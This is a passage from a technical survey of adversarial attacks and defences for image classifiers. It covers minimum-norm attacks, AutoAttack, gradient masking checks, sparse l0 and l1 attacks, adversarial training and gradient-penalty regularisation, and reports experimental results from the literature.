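DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, introduced, treats the network as linear around the current image. For each other class $k$, let $f_k$ be that class's score minus the score of the class the network originally picked, and let $w_k$ be the gradient of this difference. The estimated distance to the boundary with class $k$ is $|f_k|/\|w_k\|_q$, where $q$ again gives the dual norm. DeepFool picks the class with the nearest boundary and moves there by

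$$\frac{|f_k|}{\|w_k\|_2^2}\,w_k \ \text{ in l2,} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{|f_k|}{\|w_k\|_1}\,\operatorname{sign}(w_k) \ \text{ in l-infinity.}$$

It then recomputes the scores and gradients and repeats until the class changes. Finally, it multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just past the boundary.

For the three-pixel classifier from earlier, $f_2=-0.5$ and $w_2=(-4,4,1)$. The l2 step is $(-0.061,\ 0.061,\ 0.015)$, which makes both scores 1.14. One step is enough because the classifier is linear.

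Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM by dividing the l2 length of each perturbation by the l2 length of the image. On one CIFAR-10 network, this ratio averaged 2.3% for DeepFool and 12% for FGSM. Much of that gap could come from measuring in l2, because FGSM changes every value by the same amount, which gives the greatest l2 length possible for a given l-infinity size. The comparison also used a single FGSM budget large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, so FGSM perturbed many images more than necessary.

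Carlini and Wagner spend far more computation to find a shorter perturbation. For a target class $t$, their l2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\!\left(\max_{i\ne t} z_i - z_t,\ -\kappa\right),$$

where the scores $z$ are those of the attacked image. With $\kappa=0$, the second term falls to zero as soon as the target class draws level with its strongest rival. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack look for an image that the network misclassifies with more confidence. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and a binary search looks for the smallest value at which the attack succeeds. To keep pixel values in range, the attack writes each one as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i + 1)$ and optimises $w_i$, which can take any value.

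Score differences work better here than cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner measured an average cross-entropy gradient of about $2^{-20}$ around clean images and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial examples. A constant large enough to move the search away from a clean image is therefore about half a million times too large near the adversarial example.

The l-infinity attack needs a different objective because the norm's derivative acts only on the largest entry of the perturbation. An optimiser reduces that entry while another grows, then does the reverse, and makes little progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry by the amount it exceeds a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% each time all the entries are below it.

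The extra effort helped more in l2 than in l-infinity. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with the easiest target class for each image, their l2 perturbations had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Their l-infinity perturbations averaged 0.0092, slightly larger than the 0.0078 achieved by repeating FGSM in small steps, a method close to PGD.

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) builds on DeepFool. DeepFool looks for a boundary from wherever it has got to and stops once it has crossed one, so it has no reason to stay near the original image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, changed this in three ways:

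- FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary, and moves to a weighted average of the two. The projections respect the pixel range, whereas DeepFool ignores the range and clips afterwards.
- After each success, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and carries on, looking for a closer adversarial example.
- It finishes with a short search along the line between the original image and the best adversarial example.

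FAB works in l-infinity, l2 and l1. With 100 random starts, it took about 12,100 seconds to measure accuracy at five perturbation budgets on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. PGD took about 31,900 seconds for l-infinity or l2 because it had to attack each budget separately.

### How accuracy falls on an undefended network

The FAB paper includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 89.2% clean accuracy. The table gives its robust accuracy under FAB with 100 random starts, measured on 1,000 test images for l-infinity and l1 and on 500 for l2.

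| l-infinity budget | Accuracy | l2 budget | Accuracy | l1 budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 55.7% | 0.1 | 68.4% | 2 | 50.8% |
| 1.5/255 | 37.4% | 0.15 | 53.8% | 4 | 22.4% |
| 2/255 | 21.2% | 0.2 | 41.8% | 6 | 8.1% |
| 2.5/255 | 11.8% | 0.3 | 20.6% | 8 | 2.5% |
| 3/255 | 5.4% | 0.4 | 8.0% | 10 | 1.0% |

Every budget in the table is below the customary one, which is 8/255 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. In l-infinity, less than half the customary budget is enough to fool the network on nearly all images. The table has no l0 column, but on another undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack needed to change only 5.9 pixels on average with the easiest target class.

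The figures also fit the first-order ordering from the previous section. Under the rule for comparable budgets, 1/255 in l-infinity corresponds to 0.22 in l2 and 12 in l1. The network keeps 55.7% accuracy at 1/255 in l-infinity, but only 41.8% at 0.2 in l2 and 1.0% at 10 in l1, even though these two budgets are slightly below the corresponding values.

### Gradient masking and how to check for it

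An attack can fail because the network is robust or because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist within the budget but following the gradient doesn't find them.

One reason PGD can fail is that the classifier's scores are too large. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1. The cross-entropy gradient then becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in.

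Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network with its scores divided by a constant, such as 100, and removes the division at test time. Earlier attacks succeeded against it only 0.5% of the time. Carlini and Wagner found that this was because the scores had grown about 80-fold, which made most gradients round to zero. Their attacks, which use score differences, succeeded on every image, although the defence did raise the average l2 perturbation for a random target class on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60.

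The FAB paper has a more extreme case, a CIFAR-10 network that its designers trained with a new loss instead of adversarial training. At 8/255, PGD on cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy. Dividing the scores by a million before the same attack brought this down to 12.9%, and a larger step size brought it to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without any adjustment, because it divides a score difference by the gradient of that difference, which cancels any scaling of the scores.

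Accuracy should level off as the attack uses more steps and restarts. If it is still falling, the attack was too short. Levelling off is only weak evidence of robustness, because accuracy also levels off when the attack's gradient is zero.

Attacks that don't use the network's gradients have less information than white-box gradient attacks, so they should do worse. If they do better, the gradients are probably misleading. Square Attack, a common choice, tries random changes to the image and keeps those that help, using only the network's output scores. In their AutoAttack paper, Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with 79.28% clean accuracy. Its accuracy stayed at 79.28% under FAB, but fell to 32.34% under a targeted version of APGD and to 20.44% under Square Attack. Another option is to attack a substitute network and transfer the resulting images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network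 had 64.2% accuracy on PGD images transferred from an independently trained copy, compared with 45.8% under direct attack, as one would expect if the gradients were not misleading.

Accuracy must collapse once the perturbation budget is large enough. Mądry and colleagues questioned a paper that reported 70% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.7, because that budget allows any image to be turned uniform grey. On CIFAR-10, an l2 budget of 27.7 allows the same. Even at much smaller budgets, a curve that flattens well above zero is a warning sign that the attack is too weak. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity perturbations, using l2 budgets of 0.75, 1 and 1.25. Under PGD, accuracy was 37.4%, 33.8% and 33.2%, and seemed to be levelling off, but under FAB it was 33.0%, 21.4% and 11.2%.

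A network can pass all these checks and still be vulnerable to an attack nobody has tried.

### The 2020 comparison across norms

In the FAB paper, Croce and Hein ran several attacks on the same six networks. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used one network with ordinary training, one trained against l-infinity attacks and one trained against l2 attacks. They tested each network at five budgets per norm, and the table averages robust accuracy over the resulting thirty cases for each norm, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. PGD and FAB had 100 random starts each.

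| Attack | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 45.5% | 35.6% | 29.5% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 46.1% | 44.9% | 49.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | – | 45.1% | – |
| DeepFool | 58.8% | 56.1% | – |

The l2 column overstates FAB's lead because much of the gap comes from the MNIST network trained against l-infinity attacks, which masks its gradients under l2 and l1 attacks. Without that network, the l2 averages are 39.6% for FAB, 40.9% for Carlini-Wagner and 43.0% for PGD. FAB's l1 lead over PGD also shrinks but remains large, at 32.1% against 43.8%.

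On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in l-infinity (26.9% against 27.8%) and l2 (31.8% against 33.2%), but FAB was stronger in l1, so no attack was best in all three norms. DeepFool was consistently weak, which matters for older papers that used the distances it found to measure robustness.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because PGD has improved. A targeted version of APGD with a better loss reduced accuracy further than targeted FAB did on 20 of 25 CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255.

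### AutoAttack

That better loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to be immune to scaling. Let $y$ be the correct class and let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the largest and third-largest scores:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

If the correct class has a score of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, the DLR is $-0.4$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the DLR unchanged but would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Across 43 networks trained against l-infinity attacks, replacing the best fixed-step PGD with APGD lowered average robust accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0% when both used the cross-entropy loss. Switching APGD's loss to DLR had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 48.5%.

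AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

- APGD on cross-entropy.
- APGD on a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
- Targeted FAB, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The first three use 100 steps per run. On datasets with fewer than ten classes, there would be fewer wrong classes to target.

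The 2020 version covered l-infinity and l2. Researchers have since used an l1 version as well, but AutoAttack has no l0 test.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components, 43 trained for l-infinity and 6 for l2. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of the networks, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for 8. All the drops of more than 10 points were in l-infinity networks. The drops for the l2 networks ranged from 0.1 to 6.8 points, but six networks are too few to say that l2 evaluations were generally more reliable.

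The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well there. It failed badly on some other networks, including one defence that had 89.5% accuracy against APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.0% with the targeted DLR loss.

### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

AutoAttack still tests one perturbation budget at a time, and its result does not show how many more adversarial examples a stronger attack might find. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing it with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks in l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity.

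They began with seven attack algorithms, including a minimum-norm version of APGD, and added targeted runs and random restarts. For each image, they took the smallest perturbation that any of these attacks found. The resulting robustness curve, which they call the attack frontier, is the lowest the whole pool can produce. Because running every attack takes a lot of computation, a greedy procedure builds an ensemble that needs less. At each stage, it gives more computation to whichever attack moves the ensemble's curve furthest toward the frontier per extra query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

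They chose the ensembles using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others. Of these 30 networks, 20 were for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, and each test used 1,000 images. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack at the customary perturbation budgets, which include 40 for l1 and 3 for l2 on ImageNet.

| Norm | Networks on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Average drop in measured accuracy, 13 held-out networks |
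|---|---|---|
| l2 | 29 of 30 | 1.5 points |
| l1 | 20 of 30 | 0.6 points |
| l-infinity | 13 of 30 | −0.2 points (AutoAttack was stronger) |

The ensembles could use more computation, since AutoAttack never used more than about 7,600 queries. But in l2, even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out networks.

The corrections are small on average but vary across networks. For the four CIFAR-10 networks trained only against l2 attacks, the ensemble changed l2 accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The largest change was on an ImageNet network trained against l-infinity attacks, whose l2 accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. AutoAttack thus seems most likely to overstate robustness in a norm the network was not trained for, which is what researchers measure to test whether robustness transfers between norms.

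The choice of budget can matter more than the choice of attack. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

Every attack in the pool uses gradients, so the ensembles can overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks gradients. Scionis and colleagues suggest adding gradient-free attacks to the pool. Until then, testers still need to run Square Attack or a similar attack alongside the ensemble.

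## How do attacks work when only a few pixels may change?

An l0 attacker chooses which pixels to change and what colour to give each of them. The colours are easier to choose, because a chosen pixel may take any colour in the range and ordinary gradient steps work. Choosing the pixels is a combinatorial problem, with about $5\times10^{41}$ ways to pick 20 pixels out of the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image, and the best set depends on the colours. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) point out in *σ-zero* that finding the smallest l0 perturbation is NP-hard.

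In the other norms, a gradient attack can move between any two allowed perturbations in small steps, because the allowed sets are convex. An l0 attacker who has used the whole budget can't gradually start changing a new pixel, because even a faint change counts as one whole pixel. The attacker must first restore another pixel to its original colour, which may undo much of the attack's progress.

### Counting pixels or colour values

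An l0 budget of 20 pixels lets the attacker change up to 60 colour values, three times as many as a budget of 20 colour values.

Whether an attack's budget counts pixels or individual values can make a large difference. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 attacks. The network kept 61.7% accuracy when the attacker could change 24 values, but only 19.0% when the attacker could change 24 pixels. Changing 24 values moves the image by at most 24 in l1, which is not far from the usual training budget of 12, while changing 24 pixels, with three values each, can move it by up to 72. The budgets below are in pixels, except in the experiments of Cinà and colleagues, who count values.

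### Adding, removing and sampling pixels

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from 2016, adds pixels greedily. To push an image towards a target class $t$, it looks for pixels that raise the target's score and lower the others. In its simplest form, the saliency of brightening pixel $i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j\ne t}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

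if the first derivative is positive and the sum is negative, and 0 otherwise. The attack changes the pixel with the highest saliency, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the class changes.

In the three-pixel classifier from earlier, with class 2 as the target, the second pixel has a saliency of $2\times2=4$. The other two have a saliency of 0, because brightening the first doesn't raise class 2's score and brightening the third doesn't lower class 1's. Setting the second pixel to 1 gives scores of 0 for class 1 and 2.5 for class 2, so changing one pixel is enough to make the classifier choose class 2.

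Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack instead starts with an l2 adversarial example that may change every pixel. It restores the pixel that seems to contribute least to its original value, then attacks again using only the remaining pixels. It repeats this until it can no longer fool the network. In both methods, later steps can build on a poor early choice.

CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, avoids this by sampling whole sets of pixels. It needs only the network's scores:

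1. Change one pixel at a time to each of the eight extreme colours, where red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. For CIFAR-10 this makes 8,192 test images.
2. For each wrong class, rank these changes by how far they move the scores towards that class. Make one more ranking for any wrong class.
3. Combine two changes drawn at random from the top 100, favouring the highest-ranked. Try 1,000 combinations per ranking.
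4. If none succeeds, combine three changes, then four, and so on up to a limit.

Croce and Hein compared it with other attacks on the same undefended network design, trained once for each dataset. They used the first 1,000 test images.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST median pixels | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini-Wagner l0 | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
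| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Pointwise | 92.4% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

SparseFool is an l1 attack, but its perturbations tend to be sparse. The Pointwise attack starts from a misclassified image and restores pixels without using gradients. The two attacks that changed the fewest pixels were the only two that did not use gradients.

CornerSearch scales badly to large images, though. On a 224 × 224 photograph, its first stage alone takes about 401,000 queries. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool, but took about 55 times as long.

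### Why PGD gets stuck

Croce and Hein also adapted PGD to l0. Their attack, PGD0, takes a gradient step and then projects the result back onto the budget of $k$ pixels. If $x$ is the original image, $y$ the result of the step and $z$ the same result clipped to the pixel range, the projection computes for each pixel

$$\phi_i = \|y_i-x_i\|_2^2 - \|y_i-z_i\|_2^2,$$

where $x_i$, $y_i$ and $z_i$ each hold the three colour values of pixel $i$. It keeps the $k$ pixels with the largest $\phi_i$ and restores the rest.

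This projection is exact, but it tends to keep pixels that the attack has already changed. Suppose the attack may change only one greyscale pixel and has already made pixel A 0.5 brighter. The gradient is 0.1 at A and 0.4 at B, and each step adds 0.75 times the gradient. The next step increases A's change to 0.575 and B's to 0.3, so the projection keeps A and resets B to its original value. If the gradient stays the same, this happens at every step, and the attack never switches to B, even though changing B would do more damage.

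### Random search

Sparse-RS avoids the problem by not using gradients. It starts by setting $k$ random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for other pixels, also in random extreme colours, and keeps the new set only if the correct class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. It swaps fewer pixels as the search goes on. Every candidate changes at most $k$ pixels, so the attack needs no projection step.

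Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on two ordinary ImageNet networks, a VGG and a ResNet-50, with a budget of 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. The VGG network misclassified 42.6% of images under a version of JSMA, 82.0% under CornerSearch, 87.0% under PGD0 and 98.2% under Sparse-RS. The attacks ranked in the same order on the ResNet-50, but all the figures were lower, with Sparse-RS reaching 95.8%. Sparse-RS had only 10,000 queries per image, compared with 600,000 for CornerSearch. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled the VGG network on every image the network had classified correctly, using a median of 25 queries.

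It may seem odd that so crude a search needs so few queries. Part of the explanation is that the attacker doesn't need the best pixels, only good ones. For a linear classifier with $d$ binary inputs, Croce and colleagues proved that finding $k$ of the $m$ most useful inputs takes an expected number of queries below

$$(d-k)\,k\,\frac{\ln k+2}{m-k}.$$

With $d=50{,}176$, $k=50$ and $m=5{,}000$, that is about 3,000 queries, whereas estimating every weight separately would take about 50,000. Deep networks are not linear, so these counts are only a rough guide.

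For l-infinity and l2 attacks, a gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one is a sign of gradient masking. It is weaker evidence of masking for l0 attacks. The ImageNet networks were trained in the ordinary way, and PGD0 probably lost because it searches badly.

### Sparse-PGD: separate choices of pixel and colour

Zhong and Liu brought gradients back by splitting the perturbation into two parts:

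$$\delta = p \odot m .$$

Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as $p \odot m$, the entry-by-entry product of a magnitude $p$ and a mask $m$. The magnitude holds a proposed colour change for every pixel, and the mask is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. The only limit on $p$ is that pixel values must stay in their valid range, so Sparse-PGD updates it with the sign of the gradient, as in l-infinity PGD.

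Sparse-PGD chooses the mask using a continuous score $\tilde m_i$ for each pixel. At each step, it updates the scores by following the gradient and puts the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in the mask. A pixel outside the mask keeps its score between steps, so the score can build up over several steps until the pixel displaces one in the mask. PGD0 erases that progress at every step. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack still hasn't succeeded, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

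One version of the attack updates the colours of only the pixels in the mask, while the other updates the colours of all pixels and so explores more widely.

In an ablation on a CIFAR-10 network trained against l1 attacks, PGD0 without restarts left 49.4% accuracy. Splitting the perturbation while still updating the mask directly weakened the attack, leaving 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and random reinitialisation lowered it further to 18.1%.

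Zhong and Liu then combined both versions with Sparse-RS into Sparse-AutoAttack, a standard test for l0 that runs each attack for 10,000 iterations. The table shows robust accuracy when up to 20 pixels may change, for two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained against l1 attacks and one against Sparse-PGD. The times are for 1,000 images on the second network.

| Attack | l1-trained network | Sparse-PGD-trained network | Minutes |
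|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 65.4% | 88.3% | 92 |
| PGD0 | 39.8% | 86.1% | 750 |
| CornerSearch | 32.3% | 69.9% | 604 |
| Sparse-RS | 25.0% | 61.8% | 59 |
| Sparse-PGD, colours in the mask only | 17.9% | 84.6% | 42 |
| Sparse-PGD, all colours | 18.8% | 81.7% | 45 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 16.9% | 61.7% | 148 |

PGD0 is slow here because Zhong and Liu ran it with five restarts, nine target classes and far more steps than usual, but it still did badly.

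Neither Sparse-PGD nor Sparse-RS is enough alone, because Sparse-PGD was stronger on networks trained against l1 or l2 attacks, while Sparse-RS was stronger on those trained against l-infinity or l0 attacks. Sparse-RS also needs many queries. With fewer than about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD was much stronger on most of the networks, which matters for adversarial training.

### σ-zero: a smooth stand-in for the count

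The attacks of Croce and colleagues and of Zhong and Liu need a fixed budget. σ-zero looks for the smallest perturbation instead, by replacing the l0 count with a function that has a useful gradient:

$$\hat\ell_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001 .$$

Changing one value by 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, changing it by 0.1 adds 0.91, and changing it by 0.01 adds only 0.09. The attack divides the sum by $d$, adds a loss that is zero once the network misclassifies the image, and minimises the total. It therefore alternates between fooling the network and shrinking the perturbation.

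Minimizing a smooth approximation of the number of changed values still leaves small changes on nearly every value. After each step, σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the network misclassifies the image, and falls while it doesn't, so users don't have to tune the trade-off between fooling the network and changing few values.

Cinà and colleagues compared fixed-budget attacks on two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, where each attack could change 24 colour values. They counted images that the network already got wrong before the attack as successes.

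| Attack | Success, l-infinity-trained | Success, l1-trained | Seconds per image, l-infinity-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 38.2% | 23.0% | 0.78 |
| Sparse-RS | 72.5% | 30.9% | 0.36 |
| Sparse-PGD, better version | 66.4% | 36.2% | 0.41 |
| σ-zero | 77.1% | 38.7% | 0.29 |

Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries in the comparison with σ-zero. Croce and colleagues had reached 38.3% by giving it 10,000 queries on what appears to be the same l1-trained network. Much of σ-zero's advantage on that network is therefore speed.

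Among minimum-norm attacks, σ-zero's closest competitor was a version of the Brendel & Bethge attack, which starts from an image the network gets wrong and follows the decision boundary towards the original. On the l-infinity-trained network, it changed a median of 16 values and took 4.7 seconds per image, while σ-zero changed 11 and took 0.7 seconds. The difference in time was much larger on an ordinary ImageNet network, where the Brendel & Bethge attack took 232 seconds to change 7 values and σ-zero took 1.2 seconds to change 5.

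### l1 attacks and the pixel range

Early l1 versions of PGD were weak, even though the l1 ball is convex and PGD should work well there. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) traced much of this weakness to the limits of the pixel range.

The older attacks projected the perturbation onto the l1 ball and then clipped the pixel values. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.5, and a gradient step would raise them by 0.6 and 0.5. Projecting onto the ball reduces each change by 0.3, leaving 0.3 and 0.2. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, because the pixel can't go above 1, so the attack uses only 0.3 of the 0.5 available. Projecting onto the intersection of the l1 ball and the valid pixel range gives changes of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the whole budget. Croce and Hein showed that this exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute as the older method,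 which prevents the attack from reaching some allowed perturbations.

The range also changes the best step. The attacker can't use an entire budget of 12 on the value with the largest gradient entry, so the best step is to push that value to its limit, then the value with the next largest entry, and so on until the budget runs out. In a random image, a value can move by 0.5 on average in a given direction, so a budget of 12 covers about 24 values.

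Steps that change very few values make slow progress, so Croce and Hein's attack, l1-APGD, starts by changing a fifth of all values at each step and reduces that fraction as it runs. A stronger version starts with three times the allowed perturbation budget, then twice, and uses the actual budget only for the last 40% of its steps. Croce and Hein's l1 version of AutoAttack combines l1-APGD, run with two different losses, with targeted FAB and an l1 version of Square Attack.

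### Training against l1 attacks

Adversarial training in l1 often fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to withstand little beyond the attack it trains on. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that this is more likely in l1 than in l2 or l-infinity.

They attribute the problem to the sparse steps of standard l1 attacks. These attacks change only the values with the largest gradient entries, so a network trained on them overfits to sparse perturbations. An l1 budget also allows dense perturbations, as Shirian and colleagues showed in experiments on undefended networks, and the trained network can remain vulnerable to those. Croce and Hein avoided the problem by training with ten steps of l1-APGD, whose updates start out dense. Jiang and colleagues proposed Fast-EG-l1,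 a one-step method that avoids updating only a few values at a time.

### Training against l0 attacks

The first results for training against l0 attacks looked good. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein's PGD0-trained network kept 46.0% accuracy when CornerSearch could change up to 10 pixels, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary network and 13.8% for one trained against l2 attacks.

Stronger attacks removed much of this robustness. Zhong and Liu trained new networks with PGD0, using the same settings, and tested them against attacks that could change 20 pixels. One network had 56.0% accuracy under PGD0 but 2.4% under Sparse-AutoAttack. Another was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 4.5%. Under Sparse-AutoAttack, both did worse than the network trained only against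 l1 attacks, which had 16.9% accuracy.

Training with 20 steps of Sparse-PGD instead of PGD0 raised accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack to 36.2%, or 61.7% with TRADES. The TRADES network had 89.8% accuracy on clean images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the test attack could change 200 pixels, Sparse-PGD training reached 61.2% accuracy, compared with 1.8% for PGD0 training. Attacks during training could change more pixels than those in the test, 1,200 in the ImageNet case. Sparse-RS is too weak in 20 steps to be useful for training.

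Training with twenty attack steps per update is slow, but cutting them to one causes catastrophic overfitting here too. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that one-step training could end at 0.0% robust accuracy because a single step finds poor pixel locations to perturb. They also found that the loss surface is more rugged in l0 training than in the other norms. Their method, Fast-LS-l0, smooths the surface with a TRADES-style loss and soft labels, which give the wrong classes some probability. It reached 63.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 minutes of training, while 20-step training took more than five hours.

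Sparse-AutoAttack probably overstates the robustness of networks trained on Sparse-PGD. On the TRADES network, nearly all of the attack's strength came from Sparse-RS, which Zhong and Liu note was still improving when it reached its limit of 10,000 iterations.

Zhong and Liu's own patch experiments give stronger evidence. They adapted Sparse-PGD to change small squares instead of scattered pixels, and tested it on what appear to be the same networks. Accuracy fell to 46.7% for the CIFAR-10 network with two 3 × 3 squares, and to 10.0% for the ImageNet network with two 10 × 10 squares. Two 3 × 3 squares cover at most 18 pixels and two 10 × 10 squares at most 200, so all these perturbations were already within the l0 budget, although Zhong and Liu present the result as a failure to withstand an unfamiliar kind of perturbation. If the networks are the same, their l0 robust accuracy is at most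 46.7% and 10.0%, not 61.7% and 61.2%.

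## How are gradient and Jacobian penalties defined and computed?

A gradient penalty keeps the input gradient (one vector per image) small, while a Jacobian penalty keeps a matrix with one row per class small. In both cases, the norm to penalise can be chosen based on the attacker's norm. This choice also affects how much computation the penalty takes, because some norms need only one extra pass through the network, while others have no efficient exact method.

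### From the Jacobian to the input gradient

By the chain rule, the input gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. Let $J_k$ be the row for class $k$, $s_k$ the probability that softmax gives that class, and $y$ the correct class. For cross-entropy,

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k s_k J_k - J_y .$$

In the three-pixel classifier from earlier, the weights on the two rows are −0.38 and 0.38.

Because the weights depend on the network's confidence, one penalty can be small while the other is large. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, point out that a small cross-entropy loss makes the input gradient small even when the Jacobian is large. Multiplying both scores of the toy classifier by 10 makes every entry of the Jacobian ten times larger but reduces the gradient's l1 norm from 3.4 to 0.6, for the same reason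 that large scores can stall PGD. Training can therefore reduce a gradient penalty just by making the network more confident, and a Jacobian penalty just by shrinking all the scores. Neither change makes the network more robust, although shrinking the scores does raise the cross-entropy loss.

A condition from Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, shows what a small gradient has to come with. Let $m(x)$ be the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and let $p^*$ be the dual of the attacker's norm $p$. No perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can change a correct decision if

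$$m(x) - \omega(\epsilon) \ge \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x m\|_{p^*},$$

where $\omega(\epsilon)$ is the most by which the margin can fall below its first-order estimate within that distance. A robust network needs a large margin and little curvature as well as a small gradient. Multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies all three terms by 10, so it has no effect on whether the condition holds.

### Gradient penalties

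Finlay and Oberman penalise the squared norm:

$$L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_{p^*}^2 .$$

This is the squared l1 norm for l-infinity attacks and the squared l2 norm for l2 attacks. The unsquared penalty described earlier comes from an attacker with a fixed budget. The squared one comes from an attacker who may make a perturbation of any size but pays $\|\delta\|_p^2/(2c)$ for it. If the curvature of the loss is at most $C$, and $cC<1$, the most this attacker can gain is

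$$\frac{c}{2(1-cC)}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_{p^*}^2 .$$

Squaring also changes which images matter most, since an image with twice the gradient adds four times as much to the penalty.

The standard way to train with either version is double backpropagation. A first backward pass computes the input gradient while the software records every operation. A second backward pass through that record computes the exact derivative of the gradient-norm penalty with respect to the network's parameters. Finlay and Oberman found that this method scaled badly to large networks.

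They replaced it with finite differences:

1. Compute the input gradient $g$ with an ordinary backward pass, and treat it as a constant from then on.
2. Choose a direction $r$, which is $g/\|g\|_2$ for the l2 penalty and $\operatorname{sign}(g)/\sqrt d$ for the l1 penalty, where $d$ is the number of pixel values.
3. Compute the loss at $x+hr$, with $h=0.01$, and use the following as the penalty:

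$$\left(\frac{L(x+hr)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

4. Update the parameters with a second ordinary backward pass.

With the l1 direction, this estimates $\|g\|_1^2/d$, where $d$ is 3,072 on CIFAR-10. Dividing by $d$ puts the two penalties on a similar scale. They are equal when all the gradient's entries have the same absolute value, and otherwise the l1 penalty is smaller.

For the toy classifier, the squared l2 norm is 4.70 and the finite-difference estimate is 4.87. The excess comes from the curvature of the loss. Finlay and Oberman consider this error an advantage because the penalty then also discourages curvature. However, it discourages curvature only very close to the image. The l2 step of 0.01 is a fiftieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and a step in the l1 direction changes each pixel value by only about 0.05/255. A one-step attack with a tiny budget would produce the same image $x+hr$,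 so the method is closely related to one-step adversarial training.

Finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks of the size people use for MNIST, and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

### Norms of the Jacobian

The simplest Jacobian penalty uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The toy classifier's Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \|J\|_F = \sqrt{16+4+4+1} = 5 .$$

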